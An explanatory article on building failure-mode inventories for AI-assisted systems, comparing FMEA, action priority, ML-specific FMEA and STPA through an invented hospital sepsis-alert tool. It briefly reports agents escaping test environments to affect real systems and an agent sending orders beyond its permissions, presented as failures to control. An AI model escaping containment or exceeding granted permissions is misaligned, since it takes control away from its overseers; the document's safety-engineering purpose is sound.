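# Failure-mode inventories for AI-assisted systems, and what test coverage says about residual risk

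## What failure modes, test coverage and residual risk are

A failure-mode inventory is a list of the specific ways a system can fail, kept up to date over the system's life. Each entry gives the causes of a failure, its effects, and the controls that prevent it, detect it or limit the damage. Test coverage is the share of a defined set of items, such as lines of code or entries in the inventory, that the tests exercise. Residual risk is the risk that remains once the controls are in place. Engineers have long used all three for aircraft, cars and medical equipment, and organisations that deploy artificial intelligence now rely on them too.

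A long inventory and high test coverage are sometimes evidence that little risk is left. This evidence is limited because coverage measures what the tests exercised, while risk depends on what happens to people when the system fails, including in ways missing from the inventory. The central question of the subject is how much about risk can be inferred from coverage.

An AI-assisted system consists of an AI model together with its data feeds, software, tools and permissions, and the people who use and supervise it. A failure can start in any of these.

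### A hospital example

As an example, an invented hospital runs a tool that reads patient records and alerts a nurse when a patient may have sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The hospital sees 50,000 patients a year, and 2,000 of them develop sepsis. In testing, the tool flagged 80% of sepsis cases.

If the tool does as well on the wards as it did in the test, it will flag 1,600 patients with sepsis each year and miss 400, a little more than one a day. The 80% figure doesn't count false alarms, which come from the other 48,000 patients. It also describes only the patients in the test, who may not resemble next year's patients.

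### Faults, failures and failure modes

Engineers distinguish faults from failures, though not all in the same way. The 2015 entry *failure* in Electropedia, the online vocabulary of the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), defines a failure as a "loss of ability to perform as required". In *Failures and Failure Classification*, Rausand defines a failure as an event at a point in time and a fault as the state that usually follows it. His example is a shutdown valve that must close within 15 seconds. The closing function fails when the closing time exceeds that limit, and from then on the valve has a fault.

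In computing, the fault usually comes before the failure. Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, describe a chain in which a fault causes an error, meaning an incorrect internal state, and the error becomes a failure only when it reaches the service that the user receives. Many errors never reach it. In the hospital, a unit-conversion mistake in the temperature feed is a fault, and the wrong temperature in the tool's memory is an error. If the tool then gives no alert for a patient with sepsis, that is a failure. If the patient's other readings are alarming enough to trigger the alert anyway, the error causes no failure and goes unnoticed, and the fault remains for the next patient. The computing sense suits AI-assisted systems better than the valve example does, because software does not wear out and many of its faults are present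 at release.

Electropedia defines a failure mode as the "manner in which failure occurs". A valve's might be "does not open", and a person's might be leaving out a step. Every failure mode relates to a function and to a requirement for how well the item must perform it. Rausand gives the example of a pump that must deliver between 100 and 110 litres a minute. Its failure modes include no output, too little, too much, and too much fluctuation. Comparable failure modes for the sepsis tool include no alert for a patient who has sepsis, an alert that comes hours late, and an alert attached to the wrong record. Rausand also warns against listing corrosion as a failure mode, because it is a process that causes failures and does not describe a lost function. For the same reason, "unrepresentative training data" belongs in an inventory's causes column.

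The requirement is harder to define for the sepsis tool than for the pump. If the tool must alert for every patient with sepsis, the hospital has 400 failures a year. If it must catch at least 80% of cases, the hospital has none unless the detection rate falls below 80%. Either requirement would be reasonable in a contract, but an inventory needs the first because a missed case can harm a patient even when the tool meets its target rate.

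### Harm, hazards and what remains after controls

ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide for the committees that draft international standards, defines harm as injury or ill health in people, or damage to property or the environment. It defines a hazard as a "potential source of harm". That source is easy to identify in a machine press, but with software it helps more to think of a hazard as a state of the system that can lead to harm under some conditions. Khlaaf's *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2023) gives a similar definition. The hospital's main hazard is that a patient has sepsis and nobody on the staff knows it.

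A failure doesn't always cause harm. An AI tool may miss a sick patient, but a nurse may find the patient feverish and confused on the next round, in time for treatment. In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) divide failures into safe and unsafe ones. A train failure that brings the train to a halt is a nuisance but safe, while one that causes a crash is unsafe.

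Harm can also occur without any failure. Khlaaf criticises AI developers for treating a system as safe because it does what they intended, when the intended behaviour may itself be harmful. Suppose the sepsis tool produces false alarms at the rate its makers specified, and a nurse who is answering one of them reaches another patient too late. Nothing has malfunctioned, but Avižienis and colleagues would still count some such cases as failures, because in their scheme a service can also fail when its specification did not adequately describe what the system was for. It matters more that the inventory includes these cases than whether it calls them failures.

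A control is anything that prevents a failure, detects it, or limits the harm. ISO/IEC rank safer design first, guards and protective devices second, and information for users last, because even good guards can fail and people do not always follow instructions. In the hospital, a design measure would be to keep the nurses' routine checks in full, so that the tool only adds alerts. An automatic check that laboratory results are still arriving would be a guard. A training session on the tool would be information for users, the weakest of the three types of control.

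ISO's *Medical devices* (2019), the risk-management standard for medical devices, including software, defines residual risk as "risk remaining after risk control measures have been implemented". No product eliminates it entirely. ISO/IEC advise writers of standards to avoid the adjective "safe" where they can, and to write "protective helmet" instead of "safety helmet", so that readers do not take the word as a promise that no risk remains.

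Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. According to ISO/IEC, that probability depends on exposure to the hazard, whether a hazardous event occurs, and the chance of avoiding or limiting the harm. The tool's miss rate affects only the second of these factors. Suppose the staff notice, through their own checks, three of every four patients the tool misses. Then 100 of the 400 missed patients go unnoticed each year. If the staff come to rely on the tool and notice only half, 200 go unnoticed. The residual risk roughly doubles, even though the model and its test results haven't changed.

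### Tests, oracles and coverage

*The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, by Barr, Harman and colleagues, describes testing as stimulating a system and observing its response. An oracle is the rule, person or program that decides whether the response was right. A test of the sepsis tool might feed in a past patient's record and compare the tool's output with the doctors' final diagnosis, which serves as the oracle. This oracle is imperfect because two doctors can read the same chart and disagree. A technical report on testing AI-based systems (ISO/IEC, 2020) calls the difficulty of knowing the expected result the main challenge of such testing. Coverage is the percentage of specified items that a set of tests exercises (imbus, *ISTQB® Standard glossary of terms used in Software Testing*). If the hospital's inventory lists 40 failure modes and the tests exercise 30, coverage is 75%, but neither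 number includes failure modes that nobody has listed. The items could also be lines of code or types of patient, so the percentage means little unless the reader knows which items were counted.

### How often, how severe, how sudden

Failures differ in how often they occur, how severe one event is, and how suddenly they set in, and these three properties vary separately. Discussions of AI risk tend to sort failures into rare catastrophes and slow, subtle declines, but each label combines all three properties.

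False alarms in the middle of the night are frequent, mild and abrupt. A network fault that stops the tool's alerts on every ward for a weekend is rare and sudden, and may be severe. If the mix of patients changes and the tool's detection rate falls from 80% to 70% over a year, the onset is gradual, but each missed patient is in as much danger as before. At the lower rate, the tool misses 600 patients a year instead of 400. Failures can therefore combine frequency, severity and onset in other ways besides "rare and catastrophic" and "gradual and subtle". A gradual change can also set up a sudden failure. For example, nurses may slowly stop doing their own checks, which does no visible damage until the tool goes down.

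Reliability engineers distinguished several kinds of failure decades ago. IISE's *Z94.16*, a glossary for industrial engineers, takes its definitions from an older IEC vocabulary. A sudden failure is one that nobody could have anticipated by examining the item beforehand. A gradual failure comes from a change over time in some characteristic of the item, so monitoring may give warning of it and maintenance can sometimes prevent it. A failure is complete if the item loses all of its required functions and partial if it loses only some.

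The word "catastrophic" has a different meaning in the older scheme. Rausand calls a failure catastrophic if it is sudden and complete, and degraded if it is gradual and partial, regardless of how many people are hurt. A crash that blanks every sepsis screen is therefore catastrophic even if the nurses notice at once, return to their paper charts and lose no patients, whereas a slide from 80% to 70% is only a degraded failure. The IEC has since withdrawn the 1990 vocabulary, and its 2015 replacement uses "catastrophic" to describe the severity of consequences. Avižienis and colleagues also use the word this way, for failures whose harm is orders of magnitude greater than the benefit of the service when it works. The later sense is more useful for AI-assisted systems, but older reliability documents may use the earlier one, so they need careful reading.

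Rausand distinguishes evident failures from hidden ones, and notes that the moment of failure can be hard to observe when a function is dormant most of the time, as in safety equipment. An AI alerting tool is similar. It should give no alert for 48,000 of the hospital's 50,000 patients, so for most patients a tool that has stopped working looks just like one that works, and a sudden failure can be as hard to see as a gradual one.

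Some failures also have no onset. The terms "sudden" and "gradual" do not fit them, because both describe an item that once worked and then stopped. If the training data contained almost no patients on a drug that suppresses fever, the tool may never have been able to recognise sepsis in such patients. Rausand calls this a systematic fault, meaning one that comes from design or installation rather than from an earlier breakdown. Monitoring for change will not find it, because it has been there from the start.

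### Where the methods came from, and why learned models strain them

The best-known way to build an inventory is failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA). Analysts ask how each part or step might fail, trace the effects up to the whole system, and usually rate each failure's priority. According to IEC's *Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA and FMECA)* (2018), the purpose is to find out how items or processes might fail so that people can decide what to do about it. The method grew out of mid-twentieth-century military and aerospace reliability work. Car makers adopted it later, followed by medicine.

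FMEA suited equipment whose parts had written specifications and measurable failure rates. Khlaaf argues that this history makes it unsuitable for AI. Hardware components fail at random, at rates that engineers can measure, but software fails systematically, with the same fault producing the same failure whenever the same conditions recur. Khlaaf adds that analysing parts will miss behaviour that emerges from the whole system. The objection is strong against assigning a hardware-style failure rate to a model, but weaker against listing failure modes, since asking how a step could go wrong and what would happen next does not require failures to be random.

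A learned model has no complete specification to test against. Nobody can fully describe what the record of a patient with early sepsis looks like, which is a large part of the reason for training a model on examples. The model's behaviour also depends on its training data and on the data it receives, so a new laboratory machine can alter the output even if nobody changes the code. The supplier may also retrain or replace the model after release, and the 80% then applies to a version that the hospital no longer runs.

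Bloomfield and Rushby trace the problem to a lack of understanding. For the most critical computer-controlled systems, engineers typically aim for less than one failure in a billion demands. Testing alone cannot establish this, so they depend on knowing almost completely how the system works and what could go wrong with it. A learned model is too opaque for that. The sepsis tool is far from meeting such a standard anyway, since it misses one case in five. Bloomfield and Rushby advise trusting the model as little as possible and surrounding it with simpler guards that engineers can check more thoroughly. For the hospital, this would mean relying on the nurses' rounds and the check on the data feed. Both can fail in their own ways, so they need entries in the inventory alongside the model.

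## Building a failure-mode worksheet for a system with an AI component

An FMEA produces a table called a worksheet. Each row holds one entry of the inventory and its ratings. Car makers follow a common procedure, and in 2019 the Automotive Industry Action Group (AIAG), a North American trade body, and the German car makers' association, the VDA, published a joint handbook for it. A 2020 guide to the handbook in the trade magazine Quality Digest lists seven steps: planning, structure analysis, function analysis, failure analysis, risk analysis, optimisation and documentation. The hospital can follow the same steps for its sepsis tool.

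### From the boundary to the controls

The team first decides what belongs to the system. *Investigation into a Potential Reduction of FMEA Efforts Using Action Priority* (Barsalou, 2022) describes a boundary diagram, in which blocks represent components and arrows represent whatever passes between them or across the system's edge. If the hospital draws the boundary around the model alone, the worksheet will have no rows for late laboratory results or ignored alerts. A more useful boundary includes the laboratory feed, the model, the alerting software, the ward phones and the nurse who responds. The laboratory's machines can stay outside, but the point where their results enter the system needs a row.

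The boundary also determines who needs to be on the team. Barsalou recommends drawing people from different roles and departments, which here means at least a ward nurse, a doctor, the person who maintains the data feed and someone from the tool's supplier.

Next the team writes down what each part or step is for, as a verb and an object: "deliver laboratory results", "calculate sepsis risk", "alert the responsible nurse", "examine the patient". Each function needs a requirement, such as delivery within five minutes. The team then finds the failure modes by negating each function. For example, the laboratory feed may deliver nothing, deliver results too late, deliver only some of them, or attach results to the wrong patient.

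For each failure mode, the team records why it would happen and what would follow in the cause and effect columns. The same event can be a cause, an effect or a failure mode, depending on where the analyst starts. For example, missing laboratory results are an effect of a broken network switch, a failure mode of the laboratory feed and a cause of a wrong risk score. A team that doesn't choose one level of the system to start from will list the same problem three times. *An Analysis of Early-Stage Functional Safety Analysis Methods* (2025) recommends tracing effects both locally and at higher levels of the system. In this example, the local effect is an out-of-date risk score, and the higher-level effect is that ward staff don't know a patient is getting worse.

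The team lists prevention controls, such as a second network link, separately from detection controls. The hospital already has one detection control, a small program that messages the ward phones if no laboratory results have arrived for ten minutes.

### Rating, acting and rating again

The team rates each row from 1 to 10 on three scales. A severity of 10 means that the effect may kill someone, and a 1 means that hardly anyone would notice it. An occurrence of 10 means that the failure is almost inevitable. The detection scale runs the other way from what its name suggests, because a 10 means that the controls have almost no chance of catching the problem. The traditional way to combine the three is the risk priority number (RPN):

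RPN = severity × occurrence × detection

The result lies between 1 and 1,000. Three rows of the hospital's worksheet might look like this, with S, O and D for the ratings:

| Function | Failure mode | Cause | Effect | Current control | S | O | D | RPN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deliver laboratory results | No results arrive and alerts stop, with no sign of it on the ward screens | Network fault | Patients with sepsis go unnoticed and may die | Automatic message to ward phones | 10 | 2 | 2 | 40 |
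| Alert the nurse to likely sepsis | Alerts for patients who don't have it | Alert threshold too low | Interrupted work and irritation | Weekly count of false alarms | 3 | 9 | 3 | 81 |
| Calculate sepsis risk | The share of cases flagged falls over months | Change in patients or laboratory methods | More late diagnoses | Yearly audit | 6 | 6 | 8 | 288 |

The team then chooses actions and gives each one an owner and a deadline. For the slow loss of accuracy, it might replace the yearly audit with a monthly comparison of alerts with final diagnoses. If that lowers the detection rating from 8 to 4, the RPN falls from 288 to 144.

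The hospital should not adopt the new rating of 4, which is still a forecast, until it has evidence that the monthly comparison works. VDA QMC's *AIAG and VDA-FMEA-Handbook* (2023), a white paper from the German association's quality centre, lists confirming that an action was effective among the tasks of the optimisation step. The hospital could do this by running the comparison on a deliberately weakened copy of the tool and seeing whether anyone notices.

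Severity rarely changes on the second rating, because better monitoring doesn't make a missed case of sepsis less dangerous. Lowering the severity rating usually takes a different design. In Barsalou's example, a university used FMEA to plan student housing and rated the severity of high renovation costs at 7. The planners switched to interior rooms with layouts that are easy to change, and the rating dropped to 3.

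### Why the multiplication goes wrong

In the hospital's worksheet, a failure that can kill patients has half the RPN of one that annoys nurses. Barsalou reports that some customers require suppliers to act on every RPN above a fixed threshold, and advises against this. With a threshold of 100, the hospital would act on the slow loss of accuracy but not on the other two failures.

The ranking could be reasonable. A rare outage that sets off an alarm within ten minutes may well deserve less work than a problem that wastes time on every shift. But the RPN can't justify that conclusion, because its ratings are ordinal, meaning they show order but not how far apart things are. A severity of 10 is worse than a 5, but not necessarily twice as bad.

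The gaps between ratings are uneven in an older AIAG occurrence scale, which the software company iGrafx reproduces in its *FMEA Risk Priority Ranking Reference*. Going from 2 to 3 raises the failure rate tenfold, from 1 in 150,000 to 1 in 15,000, but raises the RPN by only half. Going from 9 to 10 raises the rate from 1 in 3 to 1 in 2, and the RPN by a ninth. On this scale the false alarms, rated 9, are 50,000 times as frequent as the outage, rated 2, but multiplying the ratings treats them as only four and a half times as frequent. It also treats a possible death as little more than three times as bad as an irritation. The first distortion understates the risk of the false alarms relative to the outage, the second does the reverse, and the RPN doesn't show which is larger.

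The ranking can depend on the numbers chosen for the severity levels. If the hospital rated its worst severity 100 instead of 10, the levels would stay in the same order, but the outage would score 400 and move to the top of the list.

### Putting severity first

Engineers knew about the problem long before they stopped using the formula. The quick reference guide *FMEA* (Moore, Weber and colleagues, 1997) gave rows with a severity of 9 or 10 first priority for action. AIAG (2008) suggested in its manual that the RPN should not be the primary means of assessing risk. The 2019 handbook replaced the RPN with action priority, and SAE International (2021), the vehicle engineers' standards body, added action priority to its own FMEA standard.

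To find a row's action priority, the team looks up its three ratings in a table instead of multiplying them. The table gives most weight to severity, less to occurrence and least to detection, and rates each row "high", "medium" or "low". For a high row, the team must act or justify in writing why the current controls are enough. For a medium row it should do one or the other, and for a low row it may leave things as they are. Barsalou compares a row rated 10, 6 and 2 with one rated 2, 6 and 10. Both have an RPN of 120, but the first, a potentially lethal failure, has high priority, while the second, a barely noticeable one, has low priority.

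Barsalou also condenses the table into a one-page matrix, which gives these results for the hospital:

| Failure | S, O, D | RPN | Action priority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outage, with a working automatic message | 10, 2, 2 | 40 | Low |
| Outage, if a nurse has to notice it | 10, 2, 6 | 120 | Medium |
| Outage, if nobody is likely to notice it | 10, 2, 8 | 160 | High |
| False alarms | 3, 9, 3 | 81 | Low |
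| Slow loss of accuracy | 6, 6, 8 | 288 | Medium |
| Slow loss of accuracy, with severity 10 | 10, 6, 8 | 480 | High |

With the original ratings, the new method gives both the outage and the false alarms a low action priority. If the outage is hard to detect, its action priority rises above that of the slow loss of accuracy, but its RPN stays lower even with the worst detection rating (10 × 2 × 10 = 200). The hospital's decision therefore depends on whether the automatic message justifies a detection rating of 2. According to the *Quality Digest* guide, the handbook doesn't allow a rating better than 6 for detection that relies on human inspection.

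The severity rating of 6 for the slow loss of accuracy is also hard to defend, because a patient missed this way is in as much danger as one missed during an outage. The team may have chosen 6 because nurses would find most of these patients anyway, but that is also true during an outage. If the team rates both rows by the same rule, the slow loss becomes high priority. No method of combining ratings can correct for rating the same harm differently in two rows.

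Barsalou simulated 10,000 combinations of ratings to compare the two methods. Of these, 5,141 had an RPN of at least 100 and 3,199 had high action priority. The methods often gave conflicting results. Of the high-priority combinations, 249 had an RPN below 100, while 625 of the low-priority ones had an RPN of 100 or more. Every rating from 1 to 10 was equally common in the simulation, which is unlikely in a real worksheet, so the proportions there will differ.

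Barsalou stresses that action priority ranks actions and doesn't measure risk. In an example from Quality Digest, factory workers sometimes placed a metal part wrongly in a drilling machine, a failure the guide rates 7 for severity, 8 for occurrence and 8 for detection. The factory ended the drilling errors by adding electrical contacts, for about $25, that kept the drill from starting unless the part was in position. The detection rating improved to 2 and the RPN fell from 448 to 112, but the action priority remained high because workers still misplaced parts as often as before and had to reposition them. The high priority was a fair reason to keep working on the process, but it overstated the remaining risk.

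### Treating model development as a production line

A team can rate only the failures it has thought of. A pump's casing, shaft and seal suggest ways it could fail, but a list of an AI model's internal parts suggests no failure modes to a nurse or an engineer. In *Introducing the ML FMEA*, Schmitt, Seifert and colleagues (2025), most of whom work at the self-driving vehicle company Torc, address this by analysing how people make the model. They adapt process FMEA, which factories use to examine the steps that produce a part, and treat machine learning (ML) as a production line with the model as its output.

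The paper divides the ML pipeline into eleven steps. Developers request data, collect it, ingest it into one store, validate it and preprocess it. They then train the model, tune it, analyse it, deploy it, validate it in its new setting and analyse feedback from its use. The paper describes 37 potential failures across these steps and pairs them with remedies that ML developers already know. Deployment has the most failures, with six, including monitoring too weak to detect declining performance and having no way to return to an earlier version.

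The worksheet keeps the usual columns for ratings, actions and owners, and comes with the steps, failure modes, causes and controls already filled in. Guide words such as "missing", "incorrect" and "too little" help the team think of ways a step could go wrong. In the preprocessing step, for example, "missing" leads to the failure mode "insufficient data preprocessing", with poor handling of missing values as the cause and a standard cleaning procedure as the control. At the hospital, this row could help the team catch a serious mistake. Doctors order a lactate test, which helps to reveal sepsis, mainly for patients they are worried about. If the developers filled in every missing result with a normal value, the model would treat untested patients as if they had tested normal.

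Some of the ready-made pairs of failure mode and control are weaker than others. For inadequate feature engineering, meaning a poor choice of model inputs, the suggested control is to document all data transformations. Documentation helps someone find the mistake later but doesn't prevent it. A team that adopts the suggested controls unchanged will have a control in every row but may still have failures that none of them prevents.

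A team also can't rate severity from the development steps alone, because a mislabelled record can be harmless in one product and lethal in another. Torc's *The ML FMEA Virtual Event* (2025) explains that severity ratings come from an FMEA of the whole system, while occurrence ratings come from the development process.

*The ML FMEA in Action* (Schmitt, Shinde and colleagues, 2026) describes applications to autonomous vehicles and humanoid robots and adds two stages to the original method. "Step Zero" covers problem definition and a hazard analysis of the whole system. A new Step 5 covers building the ground truth (the answers a model learns to reproduce) or the reward signals that guide learning by trial and error.

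Both additions matter for the hospital. In Step Zero, the team might realise that it asked for a tool that detects sepsis when it needs one that finds the patients its staff have overlooked. A tool could flag 80% of cases and add almost nothing if doctors were already treating most of them. In the ground-truth step, the team might find that the developers used the time a doctor recorded the diagnosis as the start of sepsis. The model would then learn to recognise the illness hours late, and any test that used the same records would count its late alerts as on time.

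The 2026 paper also introduces severity, occurrence and detection scales made for ML, because the traditional ones had proved ambiguous. A factory that drills a thousand parts a day can measure occurrence by counting the faulty ones, but a team that trains a model twice a year has no such count. For that team, "occurrence" could mean the chance that a training run goes wrong or the share of patients for whom the resulting model fails.

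### Sorting failures into four levels

The ML FMEA focuses on how developers build, release and update a model. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) starts from the system in use, including AI agents, which carry out tasks by calling software tools and taking actions. Its AI-FMEA sorts failures into four levels. Component failures are wrong outputs or faults in the model, data or infrastructure. Operational-loop failures occur when the system skips a check, relies on old information or doesn't stop when it should, even though each output may look plausible. Agent-conduct failures are actions the agent doesn't have permission to take. Network and governance failures arise among several agents or from the way people oversee them.

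The present sepsis tool only gives alerts. Suppose the hospital extends it so that it can also prepare orders for blood tests, which a nurse must confirm. The worksheet could then gain these rows:

| Level | Failure mode | Cause | Effect | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Component | Risk score too low for patients on a fever-suppressing drug | Few such patients in the training data | Sepsis goes unnoticed | Extra nurse checks for these patients |
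| Operational loop | Tool keeps using the last temperature after a sensor comes loose | No age limit on stored readings | Alert comes late or not at all | Reject old readings and warn the nurse |
| Agent conduct | Tool sends an order that no nurse has confirmed | Its account has more permissions than it needs | Needless blood tests and a slower laboratory | Separate program that blocks unconfirmed orders |
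| Network and governance | Nobody retests the tool after the supplier replaces the model | Contract doesn't require notice of changes | Hospital relies on an out-of-date detection rate | Notice and retesting before each change |

The level matters because it indicates which type of control is needed. More training data might fix the low risk score, but it would be a poor fix for the unconfirmed order. Pan and colleagues recommend specifying an agent's work as carefully as a junior operator's, while restricting its authority as if it were an untrusted software account. The permission check has to be outside the agent so that the agent cannot waive it.

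One incident can involve several levels. Pan and colleagues discuss cybersecurity tests in which an agent escaped its test environment, kept going, and affected real systems while oversight was weak. They assign part of that sequence to each of the four levels. A hospital that counts failures by level should therefore avoid counting the same incident four times.

Their summary table lists twelve failure modes, with causes, warning signs and controls for each, but has no column for effects and no ratings. Some entries in the failure-mode column, such as "distribution drift" (a change in the data the system receives), are causes, like corrosion in a valve. The table works best as a set of prompts, which the hospital still has to turn into worksheet rows about its own patients and staff.

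### Does FMEA suit AI at all?

Khlaaf would reject much of this exercise, on the grounds that software fails systematically and not at random like hardware. Khlaaf cites a car-safety standard under which a systematic failure has a definite cause that only a change to the design, the documentation or something similar can remove. Estimating how often such a failure occurs may distract from finding its cause. Zeller (2023), in *Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems using Machine Learning*, adds that people can't easily divide an AI model into functional blocks they understand. Zeller also argues that looking for failures isn't enough, because an algorithm may be inadequate for its task even when nothing in it has broken.

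An article on AI medical devices in Quality Digest (2026) is open to this criticism. It recommends basing the occurrence rating on validation data, so that 94% accuracy implies a failure rate of about 6%. But the rating depends on the choice of denominator, and the worksheet has no column for recording that choice. The sepsis tool misses 400 of 2,000 sepsis patients, or 1 in 5, which falls between 8 and 9 on the older AIAG scale. As a share of all 50,000 patients, the same 400 misses are 1 in 125, which falls between 5 and 6.

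The average miss rate also hides systematic failures. Suppose 100 of the 2,000 sepsis patients take the fever-suppressing drug and the tool misses 90 of them. It then misses 310 of the other 1,900, or about 16%. If 200 of 2,000 sepsis patients take the drug next year, the same model will miss about 474 patients instead of 400. The miss rate describes the model together with a particular group of patients, so Khlaaf is right that it isn't a property of the model in the way that a wear rate is a property of a bearing.

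But this is a reason to write better rows rather than abandon the worksheet. Once the team gives patients on the drug their own row, that row contains a definite cause and a design change that addresses it, as Khlaaf's account of systematic failure requires. Khlaaf also attaches frequencies to AI, in one example rating the likelihood of harmful bias in a language model's output as "occasional", between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10. That estimate concerns a hazard of the whole system, whereas Khlaaf objects to failure rates for its parts.

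At the Torc event, the defenders of the ML FMEA conceded that it is one tool among many and that using it without a hazard analysis would be a problem. Khlaaf describes FMEA as a technique for component defects that belongs inside a broader risk framework. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) also includes FMEA among the classical methods that developers can adapt to advanced AI, provided they link likelihood estimates to full scenarios leading from hazard to harm.

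The worksheet's defenders claim that it helps people discover failures and trace them to their causes. The claim about discovery is plausible. One presenter at the event said that teams tend to blame poor results on insufficient training data, when a step-by-step review might show that the data were adequate and the annotations systematically wrong. Yet the 2025 version had no separate step for creating annotations. One was added only after the method had been applied, which suggests that templates improve with use, but also that a team can complete every row and still overlook a whole stage of the work.

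Traceability has limits too. Schmitt and colleagues suggest that after a failure in the field, developers can search the worksheet for a cause they had not properly addressed. But *FBS Model-based Maintenance Record Accumulation for Failure-Cause Inference in Manufacturing Systems* (2025) describes an earlier evaluation in which causes inferred from FMEA records were less detailed than those experts listed. The paper attributes this to FMEA's focus on broad coverage rather than long chains of causes. The hospital's worksheet might help an investigator trace a failure to the incorrect diagnosis times, but probably not to the reason the developers chose them.

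A completed worksheet is not enough to infer that a team worked with "the highest level of rigor", although Schmitt and colleagues say it can support that claim. A team can write "monitor for drift" in the controls column and never check the monitor's output. An entry is evidence about risk only if it comes with a record that the control exists and a test showing that it works.

Khlaaf's other point, that an analysis of parts misses behaviour that emerges from the whole, is harder to answer. In the hospital's worksheet, the outage and the false alarms both have low action priority. The outage has a detection rating of 2 because an automatic message goes to the ward phones. The false alarms have an occurrence rating of 9, which corresponds to 1 in 3 on the older scale. If a third of the 48,000 patients without sepsis set off an alert, the same phones would sound about 44 false alarms a day,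 and some nurses would mute them. The message about the outage might then reach nobody, and the outage would belong in the high-priority group.

The worksheet doesn't link these two rows. Barsalou lists this as a known weakness of FMEA, which deals poorly with failures that require a combination of events. An experienced nurse on the team might see the connection, but nothing in the worksheet prompts anyone to look for it. System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) starts instead with the loss that the hospital wants to prevent.

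## Finding hazards that no single component causes

Suppose the hospital extends its sepsis tool so that when a nurse opens an alert, a search program looks up the hospital's sepsis procedure and a language model summarises it on the screen. The hospital revised the procedure in March but keeps the old version in the same archive for its records. The search program returns the document that best matches the query, which is the old version. The model summarises the old version accurately under the heading "Sepsis procedure", so the nurse follows it. The patient waits three hours for treatment that the new procedure requires within one hour.

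Every part met its specification. The search program found a matching document, the model summarised it faithfully, and the nurse followed the procedure on the screen. But the hospital had not assigned anyone to check the document's version.

*STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) describes real cases in which no single component caused the problem. A car-rental company in Washington State fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled any car that moved with its engine off. This happened to cars travelling on ferries, so they could not drive off in port, and the ferries were stuck until enough tow trucks arrived. The Mars Polar Lander was supposed to shut down its engines when sensors in its legs signalled touchdown. The sensors also gave false signals as the legs unfolded. This was expected, but the software requirements didn't mention it, so the engines shut down 40 metres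 above the surface.

Leveson and Thomas blame the habit of studying each part alone and then combining the results. This method works only if the parts behave the same alone as together and there is no feedback between them. The hospital's false alarms and its outage message don't meet these conditions because they share the ward phones.

### STPA in four steps

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) treats safety as a problem of control. Analysts ask which people and programs have to keep the system out of danger, and how their actions could lead to harm even if nothing has broken.

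The team starts with losses, meaning any outcome that the people with a stake in the system find unacceptable. For the hospital, the worst is that a patient dies or suffers lasting injury. The team then lists the hazards that would lead to a loss under the worst conditions. Leveson and Thomas recommend no more than seven to ten, and advise against naming parts. "Network failure" is only one cause of a hazard, and starting from it would narrow the search too early. Two hazards are enough here:

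- H1: A patient has sepsis and nobody is dealing with it.
- H2: A nurse is busy with a patient who doesn't need help while another patient does.

Reversing a hazard gives a constraint that the system must satisfy. For H1, somebody must be dealing with every patient who has sepsis.

The second step is to draw the control structure, a diagram of controllers, their actions and the feedback they receive. Ward managers set the alert threshold, the tool alerts the nurse, and the nurse examines and treats the patient. For feedback, the nurse and the tool receive the patient's readings, and the alerting software registers when somebody responds. Each controller acts on a process model, which is a person's belief or a program's set of stored values. Thomas (2024) uses process models to explain the lander's crash in *STPA Introduction*. Leg vibration produced a touchdown signal, the software's process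 model changed to "on the ground", and the software switched off the engines.

An alert could also count as feedback to the nurse, since the tool has no authority over anyone. Treating it as a control action lets the team apply the third step, looking for unsafe control actions. An action can be unsafe in four standard ways, and each entry must include the circumstances because the same alert can help one patient and harm another.

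| How the alert goes wrong | Unsafe control action | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | No alert for a patient with sepsis whom the staff have overlooked | H1 |
| Given wrongly | Alert for a patient without sepsis while the nurse is needed elsewhere | H2 |
| Wrong time or order | Alert arrives during the shift change, when the phone is between two nurses | H1 |
| Wrong duration | Alert stops before anyone has gone to the patient | H1 |

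In the fourth step, the team looks for causal scenarios that explain why an unsafe action might occur. Suppose the alerting software stops an alert as soon as a member of staff opens the patient's record, so that phones don't keep ringing after someone has responded. A pharmacist opens the record to check a dose, on a screen that doesn't show alerts, and the alert stops. The nurse sees it disappear and concludes, as the training taught, that a colleague has gone to the patient, but nobody has. As with the lander, something other than the usual cause has produced the signal.

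A part-by-part worksheet would probably miss this scenario. A careful team might list "alert stops too early" as a failure mode, but it would then look for the fault that caused it, and there isn't one. The fourth step also covers correct actions that have no effect, as with the muted phones.

The hospital could require the alert to continue until the nurse responsible for the patient confirms it. That rule needs its own analysis, because a nurse who is resuscitating someone else can't confirm the alert. It should therefore pass to a colleague after a few minutes. Leveson and Thomas also recommend using the scenarios to write tests. Here, a tester would open the record from the pharmacy while an alert was active. Running the model on thousands of past patients wouldn't reveal the problem, because nobody opens a record during that test.

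### Guide words, fault trees and triggering conditions

A hazard and operability study (HAZOP) is a structured way to think of what could go wrong. Gutfraind and Bier (2025), in *From nuclear safety to LLM security*, note that the process industries use it widely. Analysts describe what should happen at each point and apply guide words such as "no", "more", "less", "late" and "other than". If alerts should go to the nurse on duty, "other than" might lead the team to ask what happens when the rota changes and the software still has yesterday's. HAZOP suits data flows as well as control actions, but analysts use it to look for deviations from the design. There was no deviation in the pharmacist's case, because the alert stopped as its designers intended.

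A fault tree starts from one unwanted event and works down to the combinations of simpler events that could produce it. Bell Laboratories developed the method in the early 1960s for the Minuteman missile, according to Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015), in *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*. Analysts join the events with AND and OR, then find the smallest combinations that are enough to cause the top event. In the hospital, sepsis goes unnoticed if the tool misses the patient AND the staff do too. With the hospital's original miss rates:

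P(unnoticed) = P(tool misses) × P(staff miss, given that the tool missed) = 0.20 × 0.25 = 0.05

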